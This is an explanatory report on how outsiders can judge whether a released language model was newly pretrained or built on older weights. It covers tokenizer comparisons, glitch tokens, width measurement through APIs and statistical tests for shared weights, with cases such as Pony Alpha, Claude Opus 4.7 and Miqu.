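# Inferring from outside whether a released AI model was newly pretrained

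## What "newly pretrained" means and what outsiders can see

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Most of the computation usually goes into pretraining, a long first run in which the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of words. Because pretraining is expensive, developers often build a new release on the weights of an older model, their own or somebody else's. Many do not disclose this, so outsiders have to infer it from what the company has made public.

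On 11 December 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), contains dozens of benchmark scores and a price list, but no information on whether the company had pretrained a new model or further trained an existing one.

In the European Union, whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover a release depends partly on how much computation went into training it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Whether a model was newly pretrained also matters for licences. The maker of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) may attach conditions to its reuse, but can enforce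 them against a rival only by showing that the rival's model descends from it.

### From random numbers to an assistant

To start a pretraining run, the developer chooses the architecture (the size and arrangement of the model's layers) and sets the weights to random numbers, a step called random initialization. The model then processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

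After trillions of such steps, the model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. *It's All Training* (2026) reports an experiment with two small models, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until it was post-trained. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and often follow with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

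The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of Olmo 3's training, which makes it possible to compare how long each stage took. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 32 billion weights, or parameters, was pretrained for about 44 days on 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training took another day and a half. It consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, whose weights the team then merged. The model then trained for roughly one more day on another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to learn to handle longer texts. Post-training lasted about nine days, much of it spent on repeated trials and evaluation.

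Mid-training is the loosest of these terms. It reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also places it between the two in data and computation.

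The amount of mid-training relative to pretraining can vary widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 150 billion more, including long documents, an addition of 2.5 percent. The other model, which its developers post-trained on a dataset named SmolTalk2, was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 3.2 trillion more, an addition of 40 percent.

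Some developers don't divide training into stages. *It's All Training*, a paper from the AI company Pleias and several universities, describes training models of up to 13 billion parameters from random weights to working assistants in a single stage. The training text already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so the models had no separate post-training. The stages are therefore a convention, and a given model may have no border between them for an outsider to find.

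### Where a release can come from

The simplest origin is a fresh run, which starts from new random weights. In continued pretraining, a developer trains existing weights further, at large scale and on general data. Mid-training is continued pretraining that a developer does on its own model before post-training. A fine-tune also starts from existing weights but adds comparatively little training. Fine-tuning the two small models to answer multiple-choice questions increased their training computation by about 0.2 percent.

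Fine-tuning and continued pretraining differ only in degree, and people use the terms inconsistently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) classes Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2, as a fine-tune, although it was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2.

A developer can also prune, enlarge or merge existing models. A pruned model keeps only some of the original's layers or units. Llama 3.2-3B, for example, began as selected parts of the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could match its layers to the ones they came from. An enlarged model has extra or wider layers, which the developer fills with weights from the old ones before training resumes. A merged model combines the weights of several models, commonly by averaging them, as the Olmo team did with its two mid-training runs.

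Distillation is harder to classify. A developer can start from random weights and train partly on text that another model wrote. The new model may then pick up the older one's phrasing and mistakes, but none of its weights. Zhu and colleagues call such a pair independent, because they define models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they trained on identical data. The Pleias models are an extreme case because other models generated their training text (an adapted version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote the questions), but they were still newly pretrained.

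### Why "new base model" is ambiguous

A base model is a model before post-training. Some people call a base model new only if it was trained from scratch, while others also count old weights updated through mid-training. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in August 2025 as a separate download under its own name, is new only in the second sense. DeepSeek started from the saved weights of its earlier V3 base model and trained them on another 630 billion tokens in one phase and 209 billion in another, without changing the architecture. In its release note, DeepSeek calls this continued pretraining "on top of V3".

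A developer can also use "base model" to mean the starting point for its own reinforcement learning, even if the weights originally came from another company. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continuing Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a mix consisting mostly of code "to provide a base model" for the reinforcement learning that produced Composer 2, another company's coding model.

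Kimi K2.5 is the hardest model to classify with these terms. Moonshot started from a copy of Kimi K2 saved near the end of its pretraining and, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, as many as K2's whole pretraining had used. A test for shared weights should therefore correctly link K2.5 to K2, even though around half of the pretraining behind K2.5 was new. How much training separates two models is a different question from whether they share weights, and answering it requires a unit of measurement.

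### Counting the training

That unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the factor of 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, takes four more, two to find the correction to a layer's weights and two to carry the error back to the previous layer.

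A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the research group behind Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active ones. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion per token. Its pretraining therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the main stage of K2.5's added about the same again. Applied to the other models above, the rule shows how far "further training" can stretch:

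| Training phase | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B, mid-training (both runs) | 32 billion | 0.2 trillion | 3.8 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, added to V3 | 37 billion | 0.84 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2, pretraining | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5, main stage added to K2 | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |

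The rule omits some of the computation for attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text, and in a large model of typical shape it equals all the other computation at around 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek ran its second phase on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the figure for V3.1 is probably too low.

When a developer discloses its hardware, Epoch AI describes another way to estimate training compute, which is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent. For Olmo 3's pretraining this gives roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third above the figure in the table, partly because the reported days include restarts after crashes. Such close agreement depends on full disclosure. Even for estimates it labels "confident",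 Epoch AI allows a factor of three in either direction, and for GPT-4, where it relied on secondhand reports, it allows a factor of 31.

Training computation totals also differ in whose computation they include. Epoch AI adds the computation used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), by contrast, lists 4.57 × 10²¹ FLOP for a small Korean model and excludes the teacher model that it learned from. The total for a distilled model can therefore leave out a great deal of the computation that it depended on.

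### What outsiders can inspect

With the full weights, an outsider can compare two models number by number and layer by layer, and can run them on any input. But Moonshot released only the post-trained version of K2.5, so anyone comparing its pretraining with another model's has to account for the changes that post-training made. DeepSeek published V3.1 both before and after post-training. The Olmo team also released intermediate copies of the weights, the data and the training logs, so researchers can check a test of ancestry on models whose history they already know.

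Outsiders can use a closed model only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's output. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens, which provide much more information than the text alone. For example, two models may both continue a sentence with "Paris", but one may give it a probability of 90 percent and the other 55. If the API returns only text, an outsider has to estimate these probabilities from how often each answer appears in many samples, and the provider's hidden instructions or filters may distort the estimates.

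Public documents are the weakest form of access, but for some questions outsiders have nothing else. They include technical reports, price lists, and published knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here* reports that GPT-5.2 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025 and an API price 40 percent higher than GPT-5.1's. A recent cutoff is evidence that the model was trained on recent text, but the developer could have added that text in a new pretraining run or in a mid-training refresh. A higher price is also compatible with either.

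### How much a match proves

A test for shared weights produces a false positive when it concludes that two independent models share weights. A p-value helps to control such errors by giving the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the models were independent. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in all 210 possible pairs, of which 69 shared weights and 141 did not. An auditor who treated every p-value below 0.05 as proof of shared weights should expect about seven false positives among the 141 independent pairs. A far stricter cut-off would still have identified all 69 related pairs, because their p-values were extremely small.

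The probability that two models are independent depends on more than the p-value. It also depends on how plausible independence was to begin with and how well the rival explanation accounts for the evidence, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 1 percent chance of independence. A likelihood ratio takes the rival explanation into account by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of fine-tunes keep the tokenizer (the fixed scheme that splits text into tokens) of the model they came from, and that 19 percent of fresh runs happen to use the same one. A matching tokenizer then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a fine-tune, and someone who had thought the two origins equally likely should now put the odds of a fine-tune at five to one. If a company uses one tokenizer in everything it makes,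 the ratio is close to 1 and the match provides almost no evidence either way.

The ratio depends on which two explanations are being compared, and this limits even the best tests. Zhu and colleagues also obtained tiny p-values for Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion extra tokens. Such a result all but rules out that two models were trained independently, but on its own it does little to distinguish a light fine-tune from a long run of continued pretraining.

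## Tokenizers and architecture: what a fine-tune normally inherits

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually keeps its tokenizer and architecture, because the existing weights fit only those. Outsiders can compare both in open-weight models, which come with the tokenizer and a description of the layers. They can also learn something about a closed model's tokenizer from the token counts that providers report for billing. A match is weaker evidence of fine-tuning if developers often reuse the same tokenizer and architecture when they pretrain new models. A mismatch suggests new pretraining, but less strongly if developers can easily replace the parts that differ in an existing model.

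### How a tokenizer is built

Most developers build their tokenizers by byte-pair encoding. A program splits a sample of text into bytes or characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this, treating each new token as a single unit, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. In English it might join "t" and "h" early on, and later "th" and "e". This produces an ordered list of merge rules. To tokenize new text, the program starts from the smallest units and applies the rules in order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens for Mistral 7B to 262,144 for Google's Gemma 4.

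Each token has an ID number, which is also the number of its row in the model's embedding table. That row holds the weights that represent the token inside the model. An output table, which in some models is the same table, turns the model's final calculation into a score for every token. With the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1 and rows of 4,096 numbers, each table would contain about 525 million weights.

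These tables tie a model to its tokenizer. If row 5,000 has come to represent "river" and a new tokenizer assigns 5,000 to "ing", the model would treat every "ing" as "river". A developer who changes the tokenizer therefore has to supply new rows and usually train the model to use them.

### Identifying a hidden tokenizer by counting

On 6 February 2026, an anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one API. Online posts had predicted that the Chinese company Zhipu would release GLM-5 that month. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) tested whether Pony Alpha was GLM-5.

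A single token count is of little use, because it includes hidden instructions that the provider adds to the request. The blogger therefore compared the counts for two prompts that differed only by a test string. If "Hello" costs 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" costs 2,018, then "elephant" takes four. The blogger measured 17 strings in this way and ran the same strings through four published tokenizers. These are some of the counts:

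| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indivisibility | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Привет мир | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Two control markers used by GLM | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches among all 17 strings | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Six of the 17 strings, including "indivisibility", had the same token count under all four tokenizers and so could not distinguish them. Control markers, which developers use to structure a model's input, are much more informative. A tokenizer that has a given marker in its vocabulary counts it as one token, while others split it into several.

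The blogger concluded that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5, and Zhipu later confirmed it. But the counts showed only which family of tokenizers the model used, and the blogger acknowledged that a hypothetical GLM-4.8 would probably have produced the same counts. The blogger also took the emoji mismatch as a sign that the model was new rather than a further-trained GLM-4. The mismatch is weak evidence of that, since a developer can add a few tokens to an existing model.

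Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a new base model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, with 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5. Zhipu had reused an almost unchanged tokenizer in a new pretraining run. Someone who took the 16 matches as proof of descent from GLM-4's weights would have correctly identified Zhipu as the developer but missed that the model was newly pretrained.

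The method worked again in August 2026 on another anonymous model, Ox Alpha. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the research firm CTGT found that Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of the GLM-5 series on all 11 test strings. Ox Alpha also returned an error message specific to models hosted by Zhipu. Two days later, Zhipu confirmed that the model was a new version of GLM. Here too, the token counts showed who made the model but not how much of it was new.

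### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

A tokenizer change between two versions of a model raises the question of whether the developer could have kept the old weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, calling it "a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6". The announcement mentioned an "updated tokenizer" that turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content, but did not state whether the base model was new.

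Outsiders soon measured larger increases. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) submitted the Opus 4.7 system prompt to Anthropic's token-counting service, which counted 7,335 tokens for the new model and 5,039 for the old one, a ratio of 1.46. An online analysis by a writer using the name aray07 found ratios of 1.47 for technical documentation and 1.45 for code. Since the price per token had not changed, such text became over 40 percent more expensive to submit. Willison also found that a large screenshot used three times as many tokens as before, but Opus 4.7 accepts images at higher resolution, so that increase is no evidence about the text tokenizer.

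According to Latent Space's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), a newsletter issue that summarized the online debate, the researcher Nathan Lambert thought the new tokenizer meant a new base model. Others thought Anthropic could have swapped the tokenizer of an existing model and continued training it. A third suggestion was that Anthropic had used mid-training or distillation to pass on abilities from Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model it had not released widely.

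Lambert's inference relies on the usual order of work. A developer fixes the tokenizer before pretraining, and changing it takes almost no extra work only when starting a fresh run. The odds that a model with a changed tokenizer came from a fresh run also depend on how common fresh runs are. Suppose, for illustration, that a company changes its tokenizer in 30 percent of fresh runs and 2 percent of mid-training refreshes. A change then has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favour of a fresh run. If refreshes are five times as common as fresh runs, the odds of a fresh run are three to one, so there is still a one in four chance that the company reused the old weights.

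Distillation from Mythos doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 was newly pretrained, because Anthropic could have distilled into fresh weights or into those of Opus 4.6. It may, however, have been a reason to change the tokenizer, since distillation is simpler when teacher and student use the same tokens and the developer can compare their probabilities directly. Anthropic did not say whether Mythos and Opus 4.7 share a tokenizer.

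The higher counts could also come from a simple change that keeps the old weights. Deleting merge rules from a tokenizer makes it split text into shorter tokens, many of which already have trained rows in the embedding table. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1-8B without retraining, deleting the rules behind about 22,000 tokens that the model handled badly. Only about 10 percent of the tokens it had handled well then failed their tests. Nothing public shows that Anthropic did this, but their result means that even a large increase in token counts doesn't require new weights.

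### Reuse and replacement

Developers often reuse tokenizers, including other companies'. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, although all three are independent models. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models use extended versions of the GPT-4 tokenizer. Meister's *Tokenizer ablations* (2026), the most controlled example, is a set of 220 small models trained from scratch to compare tokenizers. A dozen use the tokenizers of Llama 3 or the Swiss model Apertus, but none descends from either model. Reuse within one company is even less informative. OpenAI, for instance, kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5.

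Replacing a tokenizer takes more work, but researchers have found several ways to do it without pretraining again. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes one of the simplest, which copies the embedding rows of the tokens that both vocabularies share. Each new token's row starts as the average of the rows for the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into. If "river" is new and the old tokenizer split it into "riv" and "er", its row starts halfway between theirs.

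Other methods make better use of what the model has learned. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports adding more than 80,000 tokens to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to adapt it to Ukrainian. After a few GPU hours of training, the model scored 77.27 on tasks with fixed answer choices, down from 78.18 before the change, and 11.81 on tasks that required writing text, down from 12.68.

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) presents a method for replacing a model's tokenizer without training. Using the embeddings of a donor model that already has the new tokenizer, it expresses each new token as a weighted sum of a few tokens that both vocabularies contain. It then applies the same weights to the recipient model's embeddings of those shared tokens. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) goes further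 and moves models from ordinary tokens to single bytes. It trains a copy of the model to read bytes, with the original model as the teacher.

Replacing a tokenizer entirely can still require a lot of training. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* cites earlier research in which models needed extensive continued pretraining to recover from a large tokenizer change, and needed more when the developer added more tokens. This may matter little to a company that already plans a long mid-training run. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on another 15 trillion tokens, far more than these experiments needed. A new tokenizer therefore makes a light fine-tune unlikely, but it is consistent with either a new pretraining run or long continued pretraining.

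### Glitch tokens

Two models with the same tokenizer can differ in how well they learned its tokens. Developers often build the tokenizer from a different, smaller body of text than the model's training data, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never appear in that data. The embedding rows of these under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, stay close to their starting values or shrink towards zero.

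Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and received a sensible answer. When they removed one space from the question, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model began to discuss curry dishes. "TheNitrome" is an intermediate piece of a longer token, "TheNitromeFan". Byte-pair encoding keeps such pieces in the vocabulary even if they rarely occur alone.

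Land and Bartolo developed a way to find such tokens from a model's weights. In most models, they looked for tokens with unusually small embeddings, then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent wherever the model should have repeated it. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, embedding size closely tracked how often a token had appeared in training. A list of glitch tokens therefore roughly shows what was missing from a model's training text.

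Lists of glitch tokens can distinguish models that share a tokenizer. Of 999 candidates in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 glitch tokens in GPT-2 XL, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" was on the lists for Phi-2 and GPT-J but not on GPT-2's. A fine-tune should keep most of its parent's glitch tokens, because a small amount of extra text is unlikely to contain them, so a very different list is evidence against a light fine-tune.

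A similar list of under-trained tokens is weaker evidence that one model was built from another. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained separately on the same public dataset with nearly the same tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found very similar under-trained tokens in both. Llama 3 also shares many under-trained tokens with other models that use GPT-4's tokenizer. Independent models can have the same under-trained tokens because their makers used the same kinds of text.

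Totals are harder still to interpret, since they also depend on a model's size and ability. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the smaller of two Gemma models and only 800 in the larger, although both use the same tokenizer. Tang and colleagues use a broader definition, introduced by Li and colleagues, which counts a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length in characters. By this definition, Qwen3.6-27B has 31,040 glitch tokens and Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, has 29,451. The 5 percent difference could come from a new pretraining run, continued pretraining, or post-training that improved the model's spelling.

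Outsiders can test a closed model only by asking it to repeat suspicious strings. Land and Bartolo tried this on Mistral's "medium" model after a leaked early version suggested that it descended from Llama 2. The model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This supports the claim of descent, although a model trained from scratch with Llama 2's tokenizer and similar data might fail in the same way.

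They also derived suspicious strings from Claude 2's published tokenizer. Some of these caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which fits notes in Anthropic's software that the old tokenizer was inaccurate for Claude 3. This evidence points to a tokenizer change before Opus 4.7, which Willison had believed was the first Claude model with a new one.

Researchers can also use an open-weight model to find test strings for a closed model that shares its tokenizer. Tang and colleagues cite Lennart Finke's 2025 analysis of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, as evidence that GPT-5 has glitch tokens too.

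### Layers and widths

An open-weight model comes with a configuration file that lists its number of layers, its width (how many numbers represent each token at each layer) and other dimensions. Ordinary fine-tuning changes none of these, so a fine-tune should match its parent on all of them.

Independent models can match too, because developers copy published designs. Meister trained 220 models from scratch, and 166 of them have 24 layers and a width of 1,536. GLM-5 uses two attention designs from DeepSeek, with modified dimensions. Such similarities can lead to accusations, as they did for the Korean model Solar Open, which resembles GLM.

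A mismatch doesn't rule out descent either. Llama 3.2-3B has fewer and narrower layers than its parent, Llama 3.1-8B, because it was pruned. Developers can also enlarge a model by adding or widening layers. They can convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying part of each layer several times and adding a small network that selects which copies process each token. The converted model has many more parameters and a different configuration, but its training started from the old weights.

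A new attention mechanism is poor evidence that a model was newly pretrained, because developers can replace the mechanism in an existing model with little additional training. Zhipu first trained GLM-5 with one form of attention, then switched to DeepSeek's sparse attention, which considers only the most relevant earlier tokens. According to *GLM-5*, the switch took a warm-up of 1,000 steps, or about 2.8 billion tokens, followed by another 20 billion tokens, which together make up less than 0.1 percent of the model's training tokens. In the team's tests on long texts, the converted model performed about as well as the original.

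Differences in several dimensions at once are stronger evidence of new pretraining. GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, activates 40 billion of them per token instead of 32 billion, and has fewer layers but more experts. No ordinary fine-tune could produce that combination. But the configuration alone does not rule out an elaborate conversion followed by long continued pretraining. Zhipu's own account of the training settles the question in this case.

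### Measuring width through an API

Companies rarely publish the width of a closed model, but its output probabilities can reveal it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, explain why. In its last step, a typical model multiplies a vector *h* by the output table *W*:

scores = *W* × *h*

The vector has *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, and the table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the table by the vector gives a score for every token, which the model converts into a probability. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same *d* numbers and so can't vary freely. If *d* were 2, every possible list of scores would lie on a plane, however large the vocabulary. With a width of 4,096, the lists fill a space of 4,096 dimensions.

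An auditor can therefore collect the model's outputs for many prompts and count how many are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The count stops rising when it reaches the width. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the known widths of several small open models exactly. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, nearly 6,000 outputs gave a count between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only inflate the count.

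A change in width between two versions would rule out an ordinary fine-tune, but an unchanged width would be compatible with any origin. Finlayson and colleagues also compared the spaces that the outputs fill. These differ enough to distinguish successive snapshots of one training run, so comparing them can help detect an unannounced update. But a full fine-tune and a fresh run would both change the space, so the change doesn't show which took place.

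The method depends on what the API offers. Most APIs that return probabilities do so only for the few most likely tokens. Finlayson and colleagues obtained the rest through logit bias, a setting that lets users raise the scores of chosen tokens until they appear among the most likely. If a provider removes this setting, Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to recover the full output. Providers can also falsify the result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how a provider could make a model appear wider than it is by adding random numbers to the final vector and matching columns to the output table. The successful measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo dates from February 2024 and does not show that any leading company's API still exposes enough in late 2026, so an auditor would first have to check whether the API returns probabilities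 and accepts logit bias.

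## Comparing weights: statistical tests for common ancestry

Independent models often share a tokenizer, a number of layers or a width, so a match in these traits rarely proves descent. If a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can compare these learned numbers directly with those of other models. The weights of models with a common ancestor resemble each other in ways that those of independent models do not, and the most rigorous test gives the probability that such a resemblance would arise by chance.

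### Why independent models have unrelated weights

Each layer of a typical language model contains a block of hidden units (11,008 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). Each unit multiplies the vector that represents a token by one list of weights, and a second list determines what the unit adds back to that vector. The layer sums these contributions, so swapping two units along with all their weights would leave the model's output unchanged.

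For this reason, the training data can't determine which unit does which job, such as whether unit 7 or unit 900 responds to French words. The random starting weights make one of them respond slightly more at first, and training increases the difference. A second run on the same text, with new random numbers, assigns the jobs to other units and may also divide them up differently. Unit 7 in one model then has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other.

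A common way to compare two lists of weights is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each hidden unit in Llama 2 7B applies a list of 4,096 weights to its input. The cosine similarity of two random lists of that length is usually within about 0.03 of zero.

Fine-tuning changes the weights far less than a new random start would. The model already predicts text well, so most examples require only small corrections, and developers limit the size of each adjustment to avoid erasing what the model has learned. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 52,000 instructions with answers. They went through the examples three times in batches of 128, making about 1,200 adjustments. Their learning rate, which roughly caps how far one adjustment can move a weight, was 0.00001.

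The resemblance can also survive much longer training. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) treated a model's weights as one long vector and observed that the vector's direction barely changes once pretraining has converged, even through continued pretraining. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al.) reports that the random initial weights themselves leave a lasting trace.

### A test with shuffled copies

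Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the weights of models A and B are statistically independent, as they are if the models started from separate random weights.

The tester makes copies of model A and randomly shuffles the hidden units in each one. Every copy computes exactly what A computes, but stores its units in a different order. The tester then measures how similar B is to the original A and to each copy, for example by the distance between their weights.

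If A and B are independent, A's original order has no special connection to B, and the original should score no better than a typical copy. If B is a fine-tune of A, then unit 7 in B still resembles unit 7 in A, unit 8 resembles unit 8, and so on through thousands of units. Shuffling destroys this correspondence, so the original scores higher than the copies. The p-value depends on the original's rank:

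p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

The added 1s count the original alongside its copies. With 99 copies there are 100 candidates, and if A and B are independent, each has the same 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of it, no copy matched the original's score, so p was 0.01. When they compared it with OpenLLaMA, a separately trained model of the same design, 25 of the 99 copies scored at least as high as the original, so p was 0.26. In the comparison with the first Llama model, 97 copies did, so p was 0.98.

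The shuffled copies also provide the distance to expect by chance for each pair of models, which solves a problem with raw distances. Earlier researchers had found that related models can lie further apart than unrelated ones, and had concluded that distance was an unreliable sign of descent.

However, 99 copies can never produce a p-value below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in A with a different unit in B, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity of their weights as high as possible. The test then measures how closely the order of the partners in B follows the order of the units in A. If the models are independent, the pairing is equivalent to a random shuffle, and the probability that a random shuffle produces any given degree of order is already known. With only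 ten units, a perfect match in order would have a probability of 1 in 3.6 million.

The researchers ran this version on each of the 32 layers and combined the results using Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Many weak signals can together produce a strong one. If every layer gave a p-value of 0.1, for example, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

### What the p-value assumes

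The calculation is exact only if a shuffled copy is as likely an outcome of training as the original. For this to hold, the starting weights must be drawn without favouring any order of the units, and the training algorithm must treat units alike whatever their position. Standard methods meet both conditions, but an algorithm that trained the first units faster than the last would fail the second. An extended proof also covers dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off units during training.

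Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions, so a company that knows how it trained its own model can test a competitor's without trusting the competitor's account of its training. But the two models must have the same architecture.

The test doesn't rely on any assumptions about training data, so independent models shouldn't appear related just because they learned from the same text. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and document order. They compared the models at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. Three versions of the test produced twelve p-values, all between 0.06 and 0.93. Eighteen billion tokens is a small fraction of a modern pretraining run, so the experiment alone doesn't rule out that the models would converge later, but the mathematical guarantee holds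 for any length of training.

### Results on known models, and on Miqu

The main experiment tested 210 pairs drawn from six separately pretrained models with the Llama 7B architecture and their fine-tunes, all of publicly known origin. The faster version gave each of the 69 related pairs a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that standard 64-bit form can store. Among the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so the false positive rate equals the cut-off the tester chooses.

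Comparing the models' outputs would have given worse results. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed. By this measure, Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independent models did.

They then tested Miqu-70B, a leaked early version of Mistral's "medium" model. Glitch tokens had already suggested that the "medium" model descended from Llama 2, and the weights confirmed this. Comparing Miqu with Llama 2 70B gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models of the same architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave 0.57 and 0.54.

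This result shows that Miqu and Llama 2 share weights. It doesn't show which came first, because the test only checks whether two models are independent, and it would also reject independence for two descendants of a third model. Here, Llama 2 came first, since Meta had published it before Miqu leaked. The test also can't determine whether Mistral was entitled to use the weights, which depends on Meta's licence. The p-value is a poor measure of how much training Mistral added, since the p-values for Vicuna and the much more heavily trained Llemma both fall below the same numerical limit.

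A negative result is weaker evidence if the developer had a reason to hide a model's origin, because deliberate changes to the weights can defeat some of these tests.

### Models with different layers

The first test doesn't work on a pruned model, which has fewer units than its parent and stores them in new positions. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for such cases. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit has two lists of input weights and multiplies their results together, so the two lists must stay paired. The second test runs the same text through both models and matches their units twice, once by the results from the first list and once by those from the second. The two matchings should pair the same units if the models are related, and agree only by chance if they are independent.

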